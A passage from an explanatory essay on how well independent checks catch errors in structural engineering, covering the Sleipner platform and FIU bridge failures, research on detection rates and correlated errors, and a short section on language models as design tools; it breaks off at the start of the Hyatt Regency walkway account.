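The cause is well established. Statoil, the state oil company that had ordered the platform, blamed design errors within two months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991). Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that the contractor's investigation reached the same main conclusion and that tests on eight full-scale sections confirmed it.

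The project had plenty of formal verification. Wackers describes how Norwegian Contractors wrote a quality assurance manual that followed the national standard, and how Statoil audited the procedures and required changes before accepting them. But Statoil wanted its own staff to spend less time on design reviews than they had on earlier platforms. Norwegian regulations required an independent third party, so Statoil hired the firm Veritec, but only to review documents that Statoil selected.

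Veritec warned that long, narrow blocks could make the analysis inaccurate. The design team passed the question to two consultants who were already responsible for verification within the project. One of them found that reviewers had approved similar blocks on an earlier platform. The team corrected some of the blocks but kept the ones in the tricell walls, and later reviews accepted them. So the people who would have had to redo the work decided how seriously to take the warning. After the base sank, SINTEF recalculated the forces with different software and got much higher results.

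A tricell wall is much like the walkway beam turned on its side, except that its ends are almost rigid. NAFEMS points out that, by symmetry and simple statics, the shear at each end is exactly half the load. At the depth of failure, the water pressure on the wall was about 65 tonnes per square metre. In NAFEMS's simplified model the wall spans five metres, so a strip one metre high carries about 325 tonnes and each end takes roughly 160. An analysis that underestimated the shear by 45% would have given about 90 tonnes. The designers apparently never compared their result with a hand calculation like this one.

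The engineers did check some places by hand, but they used the software to choose which ones. Collins and colleagues explain that the software could examine several thousand places in the base under several hundred combinations of load, and that it picked out the critical ones for engineers to check. It underestimated the shear and overestimated the wall's strength, so it did not pick out the ends of the tricell walls. A checker therefore needs a list of critical places that does not come from the software under review.

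Calculating the shear force correctly might still not have saved the base. The designers took the wall's strength from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code, which overestimated how much compression helps a wall resist shear. According to Collins and colleagues, under that code the wall should have held until the water reached 120 metres. That figure seems to assume the correct shear force. If it does, a checker could have calculated the force correctly, used the same code for the wall's strength, and passed the wall. But the hand calculation would at least have revealed a large error in the computer analysis, and a careful engineer would then have questioned the rest of it.

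Wackers rejects the usual conclusion that the designers made fundamental errors. No rule banned skewed blocks, each decision seemed reasonable when the team made it, and the mistake became easy to see only after the base had sunk. This helps explain how a capable team missed the problem, but it does not excuse the missing hand calculation, which the team could have done without hindsight. The company also had reason to look closely at these corners. Wackers reports that cracks had formed in the tricell corners of another of its platforms, Statfjord A, in the 1970s.

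For the replacement, the engineers went back to the hand methods used for the first such platforms twenty years earlier. Finding and fixing the faults in the computer routines would have taken too long, and each day of delay would have lost perhaps $1 million in gas income. Collins and colleagues say that by the time the new computer results arrived, the engineers had designed the whole structure by hand and most of it was already built. Wackers gives the hand calculations a smaller role, as a check on the computer analysis. The deck was joined to the new base in April 1993.

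Ivar (1997), in a paper for SINTEF, drew lessons for engineers and for software, including that commercial programs should automatically warn users when a result may be unreliable. Such warnings would help, but a checker who uses the same program as the designer would still depend on the program's developers having foreseen the error.

### When the tool is a language model

The problem of shared tools has returned with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. IStructE's *Calculation models* tells checkers to treat these models' work like that of a new graduate. It also advises against relying on a language model as the independent checker. Once a designer issues work for review, a qualified human engineer must check it and take responsibility for it.

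For category 2 and 3 structures, the designer should record which language model the team used, and the checker should avoid both that model and any tool built on it. This takes some investigation, because many engineering firms sell or use own-brand tools that run on the same few commercial models. IStructE presents this separation of tools as a requirement of the British procedure, but clause 2.74 allows the two teams to use the same software.

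IStructE supports its caution partly with a June 2025 ChatGPT answer that listed arithmetic mistakes and invented formulas among the weaknesses of language models. That argument is weaker now that newer models calculate far more reliably. The case for separate tools still holds, because it depends on whether the two tools make the same mistakes, not how many each makes. If a language model misread the walkway's supports as rigid and gave the designer 167 kNm, a checker who put the same drawing into the same model could easily get 167 kNm too.

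## How many errors checks catch

Nobody knows what share of the errors in real bridge designs an outside check catches. Measuring it would require a complete list of the errors in each design, including any that both the designer and the checker missed. Researchers have instead studied structures that failed, planted errors in calculations, and simulated design work on a computer. Most of these studies are old or small, but they give a rough idea of how many errors one check can catch, and good reason to expect a second check to catch fewer.

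### Looking back at 800 failures

Matousek and Schneider (1976), in *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken*, examined about 800 structural failures from insurance companies' files and considered whether anyone could have found the errors in time. According to the figures later writers usually quote, the next person to handle the documents could have caught 32% of the errors by reading carefully, additional checks could have caught another 55%, and checking would have missed the remaining 13%.

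This does not mean that checks catch 87% of errors. An investigator who knows which part broke can go straight to the faulty calculation, but a checker has to find it among hundreds of sound ones without knowing it exists. The sample also leaves out every error that somebody caught. An investigator who studies only ten failed structures cannot tell whether ordinary checking stopped ninety other errors or none.

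The study does support the weaker conclusion that most of the failures came from mistakes a competent colleague could have recognised. The failure at Milford Haven probably did not come from such a mistake.

### Planting errors in calculations

Researchers can measure what share of errors a check catches by planting a known number of them. In the 1980s, Mark Stewart and Robert Melchers, two engineers working in Australia, hid several errors in a set of wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame and gave it to practising structural engineers to check. They examined how the detection rate varied with the size of the error, its effect on the finished design, and the time each engineer spent checking.

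In *Checking Models in Structural Design*, Stewart and Melchers (1989) used surveys of this kind to study detailed independent checks and quicker overview checks by practising engineers. They studied self-checking using the exam answers of engineering students, who may check their work quite differently from practising engineers.

Earlier researchers had described checking with a simple formula. If a checker works for a time *t*, the share of errors found is

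1 − *e*^(−*kt*),

where *k* measures how quickly the checker finds errors. If the first hour turns up half of the errors, the second turns up half of the rest, which makes 75%, and the third brings the total to about 88%. Given enough time, the checker finds everything. With a single value of *k*, the formula also treats a misplaced decimal point and a 5% slip as equally easy to spot.

Stewart and Melchers found such models too simple for their survey results. They proposed a separate model for each type of check, taking account of the size of the error, the time available and the checker's experience. Although they called their data limited and their results preliminary, their work suggests that a single detection rate, such as "this check catches 70% of errors", means little without the size of the errors and the time the checker had.

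The same group of researchers also measured how often people make errors. *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety* (Ren, 2024), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, reviews this work. Stewart surveyed 25 small design tasks, like looking up a value in a table or doing a one-step calculation, and found an average error rate of 0.0163, or about one in sixty. If errors at different steps are independent, a design with a hundred such steps has about an 80% chance of containing at least one. Many of these errors would be harmless, but they are the reason even a careful designer needs a checker.

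### Simulating design work

Simulations can cover many more designs than surveys, but their results depend on the error rates researchers put in. De Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014), in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, simulated the design of a concrete beam in an office building. They divided the work into small tasks, such as consulting the code or calculating the reinforcement, and gave each task a probability of error. For each task, the computer drew a random number to decide whether an error occurred. If one did, the computer multiplied the task's result by a random factor and carried the wrong value forward.

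In the simulated checks, the designer repeated the work if the result looked unrealistic to the designer or the supervisor. After two attempts, the process continued with the wrong value. De Haan and colleagues then counted how many designs had the correct amount of steel in the top of the beam.

| Checks | Error-free designs | Designs with an error | Share of remaining faulty designs that the added check removed |
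|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 22% | – |
| Designer checks own work | 85% | 15% | About 32% |
| Supervisor checks as well | 89% | 11% | About 27% |

Each check removed less than a third of the faulty designs that reached it. But the supervisor's check almost eliminated designs with far too little steel, which are the dangerous ones. For an experienced designer, adding the supervisor's check cut the probability of failure from 5.2 to 1.0 in a thousand for a single beam, and from 1.1 to 0.3 in a thousand for a beam in a frame. A check for unrealistic results catches large errors more often than small ones, so it can improve safety a good deal while leaving many errors in place.

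De Haan and colleagues warn that their results are useful only for comparison with each other. The error probabilities are partly subjective and come mainly from research on people operating equipment rather than designing structures. The simulation suggests that a supervisor's check is worth adding, but it does not show that 89% of real beams are free of error.

Stewart and Melchers had earlier simulated the design of a sloping roof beam in a steel-framed building. Checks improved reliability most when each caught 60% to 90% of the errors present. Two separate checks were often enough to nearly eliminate failures caused by human error in the design. Ren reports that Nowak took the cost of checking into account and reached a similar answer, that one or two checks were best. Nowak's model treated repeated checks as independent of each other, which probably overstates how many errors the second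 check catches.

Checking each task once can still leave considerable risk. In a simulation Stewart published in 1993, one check after every task removed about 80% of the errors in a concrete beam's design and about 90% of those in its construction, but the beam was still 2.8 times as likely to fail as one built without errors.

Ren ran a newer simulation of a concrete floor slab spanning five metres. Each check had an 80% chance of noticing an error, and a noticed error had a 90% chance of being corrected, so a check had a 72% chance of getting an error corrected. Checks raised the share of simulated slabs with their intended level of safety from 50.9% to 83.2%, and cut the share that became more likely to fail from 22.0% to 7.4%. The 72% was an assumption, because nearly fifty years after Matousek and Schneider's study, Ren still had no good measurement of checking to use. Ren called for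 researchers to collect one.

### What a second check adds

Let *p* be the chance that the designer makes an error at a given step. Let *c*₁ be the share of errors that the first check catches, and *c*₂ the share of *the errors it missed* that the second check catches. The chance that an error survives both checks is

*p* × (1 − *c*₁) × (1 − *c*₂).

If the probability *p* that the designer makes an error in a step is 0.01, and each of two checks catches 70% of the errors that reach it, the probability that a step still has an error after both checks is 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0009. In 10,000 steps, the designer makes 100 errors, the first check leaves 30 and the second leaves 9.

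If the second check catches only 30% of the errors the first one missed, it leaves 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.0021, or 21 errors instead of 9. If the second checker misses exactly the same errors as the first, all 30 remain.

The second checker can miss most of the remaining errors without being lazy or copying the first, because the errors that survive a check tend to be the difficult ones. For example, if 400 of 700 errors are obvious to any engineer and each checker finds only 30% of the other 300, either checker working alone would find 400 + 90 = 490 errors, or 70%. But the second checker receives only the 210 hard errors that the first one missed, and would find 30% of those.

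| | Obvious errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the design | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| Left after the first check | 0 | 210 | 210 |
| Left after the second check | 0 | 147 | 147 |

If the second checker had caught 70% of the remaining errors, only 63 would be left. The general rule is that if *m* is the chance that a checker misses a particular error, the share of errors that two equally good checkers both miss is

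(average of *m*)² + variance of *m*.

Here the average is 0.3 and the variance is 0.12, which gives 0.3² + 0.12 = 0.21. The more the errors differ in how hard they are to catch, the fewer additional errors a second check of the same kind will catch. Eckhardt and Lee worked out the mathematics of this effect for computer programs in 1985.

A second checker can do much better if they find different things difficult than the first checker does, as an overview check could with the walkway beam. It therefore makes sense for a client who can afford two checks to have them done by different methods.

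### The 27 programs

The best-known test of whether people working separately make different mistakes comes from software. Some engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program, then running all the versions together and taking a majority vote on their outputs. If the versions fail independently, the vote should almost always be right.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

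Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 130 inputs. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Knight and Leveson examined the faults with Susan Brilliant and found that some programmers had made the same logical mistake in a difficult part of the problem. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs. Both patterns fit the idea that some parts of a problem are harder than others for almost everyone.

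Algirdas Avižienis and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had developed the voting method, objected that the experiment had not followed the method's rules for developing the versions and that its acceptance tests were too weak. They argued that proper development would have removed the faults before the comparison began. Critics also pointed to the programmers' lack of experience. Knight and Leveson replied in print in 1990 that they had tested only whether the failures were independent and had never claimed that multiple versions were useless. They also noted that their critics had used students in their own experiments.

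The reply is convincing on that narrow point. Multiplying two failure rates assumes that the failures are independent, and here that assumption made the result wrong by a factor of about ten. But we can't tell from one small program written by students how large the factor would be for two firms of bridge engineers, or for two AI models trained on similar data.

The extra versions were still worth having. In the same data, a vote among three programs failed about 19 times less often, on average, than a single program. If the failures had been independent, the improvement would have been several hundredfold.

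Engineers comparing calculations can also detect mistakes when their figures disagree, and different mistakes about the same beam usually produce different figures. The experiment did not measure this advantage.

### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals have studied second checks more closely than engineering firms have, because a nurse may give dozens of drugs in a shift and an observer can record every one. The article *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, by the consultancy Human Reliability, collects the main findings.

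Researchers distinguish independent double checks from primed ones. In an independent check, the second nurse works out what the drug and dose should be without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals the answer, for example by asking, "Can you check this is morphine 5mg?" The second nurse then tends to look for signs that the answer is right. The British ban on exchanging calculation sheets guards against the same tendency.

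Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give medicines to children in hospital. When the rules required a double check, nurses did one more than 90% of the time, but the check was independent in only 1% of administrations. Required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. When nurses chose to double-check a drug that did not require it, errors fell by a small but significant amount, perhaps because the nurses were paying attention to a risk they had noticed themselves. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier studies and found too little evidence to say that two checks led to fewer medication errors than one.

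This is evidence that requiring a second signature achieves little by itself. It is much weaker evidence about whether independent checks work, because Westbrook and colleagues saw few of them.

Results from other industries are no more encouraging. McMullan and colleagues (2023) found only nine quantitative studies of two-person checking outside healthcare, and no evidence from any industry they covered that two people detected more errors than one. In three studies of chemical manufacturing tasks, people working in pairs cross-checked an automated system less than people working alone, and noticed fewer of its failures. Most of the studies were small, and the participants were often students. Participants also tended to work side by side, whereas the checker of a large bridge works for another firm and builds a separate model.

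One likely reason for these results is that each person relies on the other. Human Reliability tells of a site where errors kept getting through and managers kept adding checks, until seven people were checking the same thing, though the writer admits the number may have grown in the retelling. They all checked together, and each probably assumed someone else was looking properly. The article recommends separating the checks in time and place, and having the checker write down a reading instead of initialling a box.

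Ren asked experts in the Dutch construction industry to estimate how much such conditions affect a checking task. Their middle estimates were that blind trust in others makes an error about ten times as likely, and that a heavy workload with too little time or money makes it about twelve times as likely. These estimates were very uncertain. For workload, the plausible range ran from almost no effect to a fiftyfold increase. Each estimate came from a panel of seven people, and the weighting method gave one person most of the influence.

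### Measuring a particular check

Recent research on engineers focuses more on how they find errors than on how many they find. For *How Structural Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results*, Hanson (2021) interviewed 35 structural engineers and compiled 145 pieces of information about the causes of errors and the ways experienced engineers notice them. In a trade article on process plants, Flower analyses 1,552 findings about safety in engineering designs. The most common problem in the systems that release dangerous pressure was missing data, so reviewers could not confirm that the design was sound. We cannot calculate a detection rate from either source, because nobody knows how many errors the engineers and reviewers missed.

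Software firms can more easily measure how many errors reviews catch, because later testing finds many of the ones that reviewers miss. In *Design and Code Inspections* (1976), Michael Fagan of IBM compared formal inspections with less formal walk-throughs, in which a programmer takes colleagues through the code. The inspected sample had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines. An error in a bridge, by contrast, may stay hidden for decades because the safety factor covers it or the bridge never carries its full load.

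Published rates may also overstate how many errors everyday checks catch, because the checker may be less experienced than the client expects. Trevelyan (2016) describes an Australian company that designed and built mineral processing plants and wanted to know why its projects ran late and over budget. Its engineers thought they were too busy to do the checking, so they passed it to the most junior staff. A client who had read only the procedure would have expected experienced engineers to do it.

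All these figures also concern accidental errors. None of the researchers studied designers who deliberately chose flaws that checkers tend to miss, and checkers would presumably catch a smaller share of those.

An organisation can estimate what share of errors its own checks catch by planting errors in a spare copy of the calculations, as Stewart and Melchers did. If the checker finds 14 out of 20, the best estimate of the detection rate is 70%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The planted errors also need to resemble real ones, and inventing a mistaken assumption that a good engineer might make is much harder than changing a digit.

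Another way to estimate the total number of errors is to compare the lists of two checkers who worked separately. If the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15 and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The checkers have found 25 different errors between them, so about five remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting how many fish in the next are marked.

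The method assumes that every error is equally easy to find, so it is least reliable when the checkers have the same blind spots. In the earlier example with 700 errors, each checker working alone would find 490, and 427 would be on both lists. The estimated total would be 490 × 490 ÷ 427, or about 562. The two lists together would contain 553 different errors, so the checkers would conclude that about nine were left, when there were 147.

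## How a checked bridge still collapsed: Florida International University, 2018

These detection rates apply only if the checker looks at the part that contains the error. An outside firm certified the design of a footbridge at Florida International University (FIU) in Miami without checking the joints between the bridge's members, and one of those joints failed. At 1:46 p.m. on 15 March 2018, the unfinished main span fell onto an eight-lane road where cars were waiting at a red light. The collapse killed a construction worker and five people in the cars, and injured ten others.

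The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, took 19 months to reach its conclusions. *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida, March 15, 2018* (NTSB, 2019) gives the probable cause as the designer's errors in calculating the joint's load and strength. The outside firm's inadequate review contributed to the collapse.

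FIU owned the project but had no professional engineers on staff. It hired the contractor MCM to design and build the bridge. MCM subcontracted the design to FIGG Bridge Engineers, which hired Louis Berger to check it. Bolton, Perez and Associates inspected the construction for FIU. The Florida Department of Transportation (FDOT) reviewed the plans and had authority over the road.

### A truss with a single line of members

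A truss is a frame of straight members joined in triangles. Most truss bridges have two, one along each side, and engineers usually make them of steel because some members are in tension, which concrete resists poorly. The FIU bridge had one concrete truss, which ran down the middle of the walkway and connected the deck to a concrete canopy.

The brief called for a distinctive landmark, so the bridge was to look as if cables held it up from a tall mast. In place of cables it would have steel pipes, which would reduce vibration but carry none of the weight. Each diagonal had to line up with a pipe, so the diagonals all differed in length and angle. The NTSB found no other bridge like it.

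The main span was 53 metres long and had twelve members, numbered from the south. At the north end, the last diagonal, member 11, came down to the deck at about 32 degrees and met a vertical post, member 12. Like the foot of a ladder leaning against a wall, member 11 pressed down and also tended to slide outwards, towards the end of the bridge. The builders had cast the deck first and the members on top of it later, which left a seam between the old concrete and the new. Only friction, the steel bars crossing the seam and, to some extent, the post kept the joint from sliding.

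The bridge had only one truss, so when a joint failed, the load had no other route to the ground. A second truss might have carried some of it. FIGG nevertheless classed the bridge as redundant, so it did not increase the loads by the extra 5% that the American bridge code recommends for structures without a second route. The 5% would not have saved the bridge, because the errors at the joint were much larger.

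### Two errors at the same joint

The demand on the joint was the sideways push from member 11, and the joint's capacity was its resistance to sliding. Both are given here in kips. One kip is 1,000 pounds of force, or a little under half a tonne. FIGG calculated a demand of 978 kips and a capacity of 1,369 kips, so the joint seemed to have ample spare capacity.

After the collapse, four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) each modelled the span with different software. Their figures for the demand ranged from 1,806 to 1,846 kips, a difference of about 2%. FIGG's figure was about 850 kips, or 46%, too low.

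FIGG had built four models, and the one that represented the completed bridge gave a much better figure, about 1,990 kips. NTSB could not determine why FIGG used the lower result. One possible reason is that the central pylon and a second span would have taken much of the push at this joint in the completed bridge. But the main span had to stand alone while the contractor built the rest.

The other error concerned the capacity. With the values FIGG chose, the code's formula for the joint comes down to

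capacity = 0.9 × (strength of the steel crossing the seam + clamping force).

The clamping force, which presses the two surfaces together, is the downward part of the force in member 11. FIGG used 288 kips for the steel and 1,233 kips for the clamping force, which gives 0.9 × (288 + 1,233) = 1,369 kips.

The usual load factor for a bridge's weight is 1.25. But weight adds to the clamping force, which strengthens the joint, so a cautious engineer uses a lower factor when calculating that force. FIGG still used 1.25. It also included the weight of pedestrians, multiplied by 1.75, which supplied about 184 kips of the clamping force even though no pedestrians were on the bridge yet. FHWA strongly recommends a factor of 0.90 on the bridge's weight in this calculation, although the code does not explicitly require it. FHWA's own check used 1.0, the highest value it considered defensible.

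| | FIGG's design | FHWA's check |
|---|---|---|
| Demand (kips) | 978 | 1,806 to 1,846 |
| Clamping force (kips) | 1,233 | 967 |
| Capacity (kips) | 1,369 | 1,130 |
| Demand ÷ capacity | 0.71 | About 1.6 |

To pass FHWA's check, the joint would have needed nearly four times as much steel across the seam.

A checker could have noticed that FIGG's figures were inconsistent. FIGG took the full clamping force from its model of the completed bridge but counted only half of the sideways push from the same model. At 32 degrees, a diagonal pushes sideways about 1.6 times as hard as it pushes down, so a clamping force of 1,233 kips comes with a sideways push of about 1,990 kips.

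An overview check by hand would also have revealed a problem. The span weighed about 1,900 kips, so its north support carried about 950. If 70% of that came down through member 11, the sideways push would be 950 × 0.7 × 1.6, or about 1,060 kips. Even before safety factors, that is more than FIGG's figure of 978 kips, which was supposed to include them.

The FHWA engineers knew which joint had failed, but a checker who went through the joints one by one would not have needed to know. FHWA found that demand exceeded capacity at four of the eleven joints. At the south end joint, demand was more than twice capacity, a worse ratio than at the joint that failed. The south end joint held because the much thicker concrete around it added strength that the calculation did not include.

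The construction of the joint weakened it further. Four vertical sleeves and a drain pipe ran through the concrete there, leaving less of it to resist the load. FIGG assumed in its calculation that the builders would roughen the hardened concrete before casting the members, but did not mention this for the truss joints in its drawings. Florida's standard specification called for roughening, but the builders did not do it. The contractor still does not bear the main responsibility, because FHWA had already assumed a rough surface when it calculated its figure of 1,130 kips.

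### The peer review

Florida calls an independent check a peer review, and its rules required one of the more demanding checks a bridge can get. They put this bridge in category 2, the stricter of two categories, because it was made of post-tensioned concrete and used methods new to the state. The checker had to come from a firm with no other role in the project. The checker also had to use a different computer program from the designer's, which Britain does not require.

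The funding arrangements for the review were much weaker. The design team was supposed to pay for it, but FIGG had not budgeted for an outside checker and had planned to give the work to another of its own offices. FDOT told FIGG in June 2016 that this was not allowed, and FIGG asked for bids.

Louis Berger offered to do the work for $110,000, and two other firms bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger said that its price covered a very thorough review and that a lower fee might mean less effort, but it also asked for a chance to improve its offer. It accepted $61,000 the next day and also cut the time from ten weeks to seven. MCM later agreed to cover the fee.

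The firms confirmed in writing that the scope of the work was unchanged. According to NTSB, the original bid had included analysis of the joints. After the collapse, the Louis Berger engineer who did the review said he had suggested analysing them, but that the budget and time for it "was not agreed upon with the designer". NTSB found no evidence that anyone had revised the contract. FIGG therefore paid for only part of the review it was entitled to, and everyone else had reason to think the review was complete.

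Louis Berger was also not qualified for the job. Florida required at least three engineers who each had five years' experience designing complex concrete bridges, and FDOT had rejected the firm's application in 2013 because it didn't have them. FDOT's website later mistakenly listed the firm as qualified. Louis Berger told FIGG that it was qualified, citing the website, and FIGG did not ask for the official letter. FDOT accepted the firm's certificates without checking its own records.

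The review used a single computer model of the completed bridge to calculate the forces in the members. It did not cover the joints or the stages of construction. A checker who examined the joints only in the completed bridge might still have passed the one that failed, because the pylon and second span would have helped support it. The joint was dangerous while the span stood alone without them.

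Florida's manual did not specifically tell checkers to verify every joint, and the NTSB concluded that the collapse might not have happened if it had. But the manual required the checker to confirm the design results independently, and the design codes named in the contract required analysis of the construction stages. A competent checker should not have needed a separate instruction to verify the joints of a truss.

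In June 2016, FDOT's engineers had told FIGG to pay particular attention to this kind of sliding force "through all phases of stressing", and FIGG replied that its final design would verify the stresses at each step. That September, FDOT's engineers suggested enlarging the concrete where the truss met the ends of the deck. FIGG answered that its analysis showed no need for the extra concrete and that pedestrians might trip on it. FDOT did not pursue the suggestion.

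Thirty-seven people working for the university, the state and other public bodies reviewed the plans. FDOT's structures office did no calculations of its own and did not review FIGG's, because the peer review was supposed to verify the design. The peer review was the only one meant to include calculations, and it had not covered the part that failed.

### Nineteen days of cracks

On 24 February 2018, workers in a yard beside the road removed the supports under the finished span, so it carried its own weight for the first time. They heard a loud crack and found that the concrete had split where member 11 met the deck. The inspector reported the split and said it needed special attention. FIGG asked for clearer descriptions of where the cracks were and said it expected MCM to seal them.

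On 10 March, transporters moved the span onto its piers. During the move, its ends extended beyond the transporters, which would have put member 11 in tension, so the builders had post-tensioned that member with two steel rods. Once the span was in place, they released the rods, as FIGG had planned, and the cracks immediately got much worse.

Some of the cracks were more than 40 times as wide as the limit of about 0.4 millimetres that is often acceptable in reinforced concrete. On 12 March, MCM sent FIGG photographs and wrote that some of the cracks were "rather large and/or of concern". Over the next three days, FIGG told other parties at least four times that the cracks were not a safety problem.

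Because the cracks had grown when the builders released the rods, FIGG's remedy was to tighten them again. But the rods lay along the diagonal, so tightening them pushed the joint sideways about 1.6 times as hard as it pressed the joint together. Since the rods were last tight, the concrete in the joint had also broken, part of it had shifted north, and the span had come to rest on different supports.

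Several people asked questions that could have stopped the work. The specialist firm that tensioned the rods thought FIGG should analyse the bridge before anyone did more work on it, but MCM replied that the firm had misunderstood and that FIGG had already confirmed there was no safety concern. The inspector learned of the plan at a meeting on the morning of 15 March, asked for a peer review of the repairs, and was told that the tightening was about to begin. FIGG's engineer of record, who was legally responsible for the design, did not seek a review because he saw the tightening as returning the bridge to its "pre-existing condition" rather than changing the design.

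He had looked at the cracks an hour before the meeting. According to the inspector's minutes, he said they looked more significant in person than in the photographs. FIGG's minutes omit that remark and record that nobody expressed concern about safety. The span collapsed that afternoon, just after the crew finished tightening the rods.

The road below was still open. FIGG and MCM knew how to get it closed, because they had done it five days earlier to move the span. FDOT, FIU and the inspector also had the power to act. In a separate statement, NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that every organisation seemed to have reasoned that if the engineer of record said the bridge was fine, it must be. Each party had likewise relied on a peer review certificate that someone else was supposed to have earned.

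### How the firms responded

FIGG told investigators that the bridge was redundant because it had many steel tendons and rods inside the concrete. NTSB accepted that the steel gave the members some internal redundancy, but the steel did not give the load a second route if a whole member failed. Louis Berger maintained that analysing the construction stages was not part of its scope. Landsberg called the firm's explanation about money "disingenuous and unconscionable". Insurance Journal's *NTSB* (2019) reports that FIU said it had relied on professionals to tell it about safety concerns, and that FIGG, Louis Berger and FDOT did not immediately comment on the findings.

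Equipment World reports that OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, had reached similar findings earlier in 2019. That is weaker support than it seems, because OSHA had taken part in NTSB's investigation until NTSB removed it for publishing a report that contained large portions of NTSB's unpublished draft. FHWA's four models are better evidence, although the engineers who built them worked for the same agency and used the same design code.

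### What changed afterwards

NTSB can recommend changes but cannot impose them. It asked FDOT to require three things that would have made a difference here:

- The peer review of a category 2 structure must cover the forces at every joint.
- The checker must produce its official letter of qualification before it may sign the final certificates.
- When structural cracks first appear during construction, someone must close the bridge and the road beneath it until supports can carry the full weight.

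It also asked FDOT to have its own staff inspect unusual bridges that local bodies build, and told FIGG to train its engineers to calculate the clamping force.

Since Florida changed its law in July 2019, FDOT must review the design of any transport project on, under or over its land, whoever pays for it. FDOT (2021) puts every type of structure that is not on a list of ordinary ones into category 2, so a new kind of bridge gets the stricter treatment unless the state's structures office exempts it. For bridges that the department does not own, FDOT (2024) requires the designer to be a firm that the department has approved in advance, and this now applies to footbridges too. The designer must submit peer review certificates with the design at 90% and at 100% completion, and must settle all comments before moving on.

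FDOT's *Welcome to Structures Plans Review* explains that the state's structures office also reviews every category 2 structure that a local body builds with federal money. The office also manages independent departmental reviews on projects with unconventional contracts. With these reviews, at least one check of the design should be outside the designer's control. None of the NTSB's recommendations addressed the arrangement that led to the fee cut, in which the designer chose and paid the checker.

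Federal reform was narrower. The NTSB asked FHWA and the association of state highway officials, which writes the bridge code, to strengthen the rules on sliding joints. It also asked the association to add guidance on redundancy. The NTSB did not ask for a national peer review requirement. Federal regulations make state transport departments responsible for supervising federally funded projects run by local bodies, but that rule already applied to the FIU bridge.

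A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers later published *Florida International University Pedestrian Bridge Collapse*, a commentary on the recommendations. It stresses the need to define each party's responsibilities when a contractor both designs and builds. At FIU, several parties had the authority to close the road, but none had the specific duty to do so.

### Signs that the check was hollow

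A university official with no engineering training could have found most of the warning signs in the paperwork. Louis Berger's price fell by 45% and its time by 30% while the written scope stayed the same, which was suspicious. The low fee alone would not have been a warning sign, since another firm had bid only $2,000 more than Louis Berger finally accepted. The official could have asked both firms what work they had dropped.

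The timetable was another sign, because it gave Louis Berger two weeks, from 17 to 31 August 2016, to model the entire bridge and work out the loads on it. Nobody seems to have built a bridge of this kind before.

The checker was also supposed to supply a list of its comments, with the designer's answers, when the design was 90% complete. FDOT let FIGG submit the plans for the main structure without this list, and later said that the final certificate had met the same purpose. But a certificate shows only that the checker was satisfied at the end, so it could not replace a list showing what the checker had looked at. A thorough review of such an unusual bridge would almost certainly have raised some difficult questions. FDOT asked for the comments in November 2017, nine months after the last certificate.

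In the certificates, Louis Berger stated that it had verified the plans and that they complied with state and federal requirements, but it did not specify which parts of the bridge it had analysed, or at which stages of construction. An outsider can ask a checker for this information as a table with a row for each member and joint, a column for each stage, and the designer's and the checker's figures in every cell. Louis Berger would have had no figure to enter for the joint between members 11 and 12 at the stage when the span stood alone on its piers.

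## Controlling changes between the approved design and the finished structure

A checker who fills in every cell of such a table has still checked only a design on paper. Fabricators and builders nearly always change some of it, perhaps because a steel section is out of stock or a bolt is impossible to reach. Most of these changes are harmless, but some invalidate the check because the checker's figures no longer describe the structure being built. Engineers guard against this with change control, the rule that any change to an approved design goes back through checking and approval.

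Many changes first appear on the shop drawings. These are the detailed drawings that the fabricator, the firm that cuts and welds the steel, makes from the designer's drawings and uses in the factory. A change on the shop drawings for a Kansas City hotel doubled the load on six connections, and no engineer calculated the effect.

### The walkways at the Hyatt Regency

On 17 July 1981, between 1,500 and 2,000 people went to a dance in the atrium of the Hyatt Regency hotel, which had been open for about a year. Three walkways crossed the atrium. The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one, and the third-floor walkway hung separately to one side. At 7:05 p.m. the fourth-floor walkway came off its supports, and both it and the walkway below fell onto the crowd, killing 114 people.

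The mayor asked a federal laboratory, the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), to find the cause. Its *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) describes how the walkways hung from the roof. Each walkway had four spans of about nine metres. Where two spans met, they rested on a steel beam that ran crosswise under the walkway, and a steel rod held up each end of the beam. The fourth-floor walkway had three such beams, so it hung from six rods.

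The fabricator, Havens Steel, made each crosswise beam by welding two U-shaped lengths of steel into a hollow box, with their open sides facing each other. Each rod passed through holes in the top and bottom of the box, and the beam sat on a nut and washer underneath. The holes were on the weld line, so the nut pressed upwards on the weakest part of the beam.

On the approved drawings, each rod ran in one piece from the roof through the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam. This was awkward to make, because much of the rod had to be threaded to get a nut into place at the fourth floor. The shop drawings replaced it with two shorter rods, one running from the roof to the fourth-floor beam and the other from the same beam, ten centimetres further in, down to the second floor.

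### Two people on one rope

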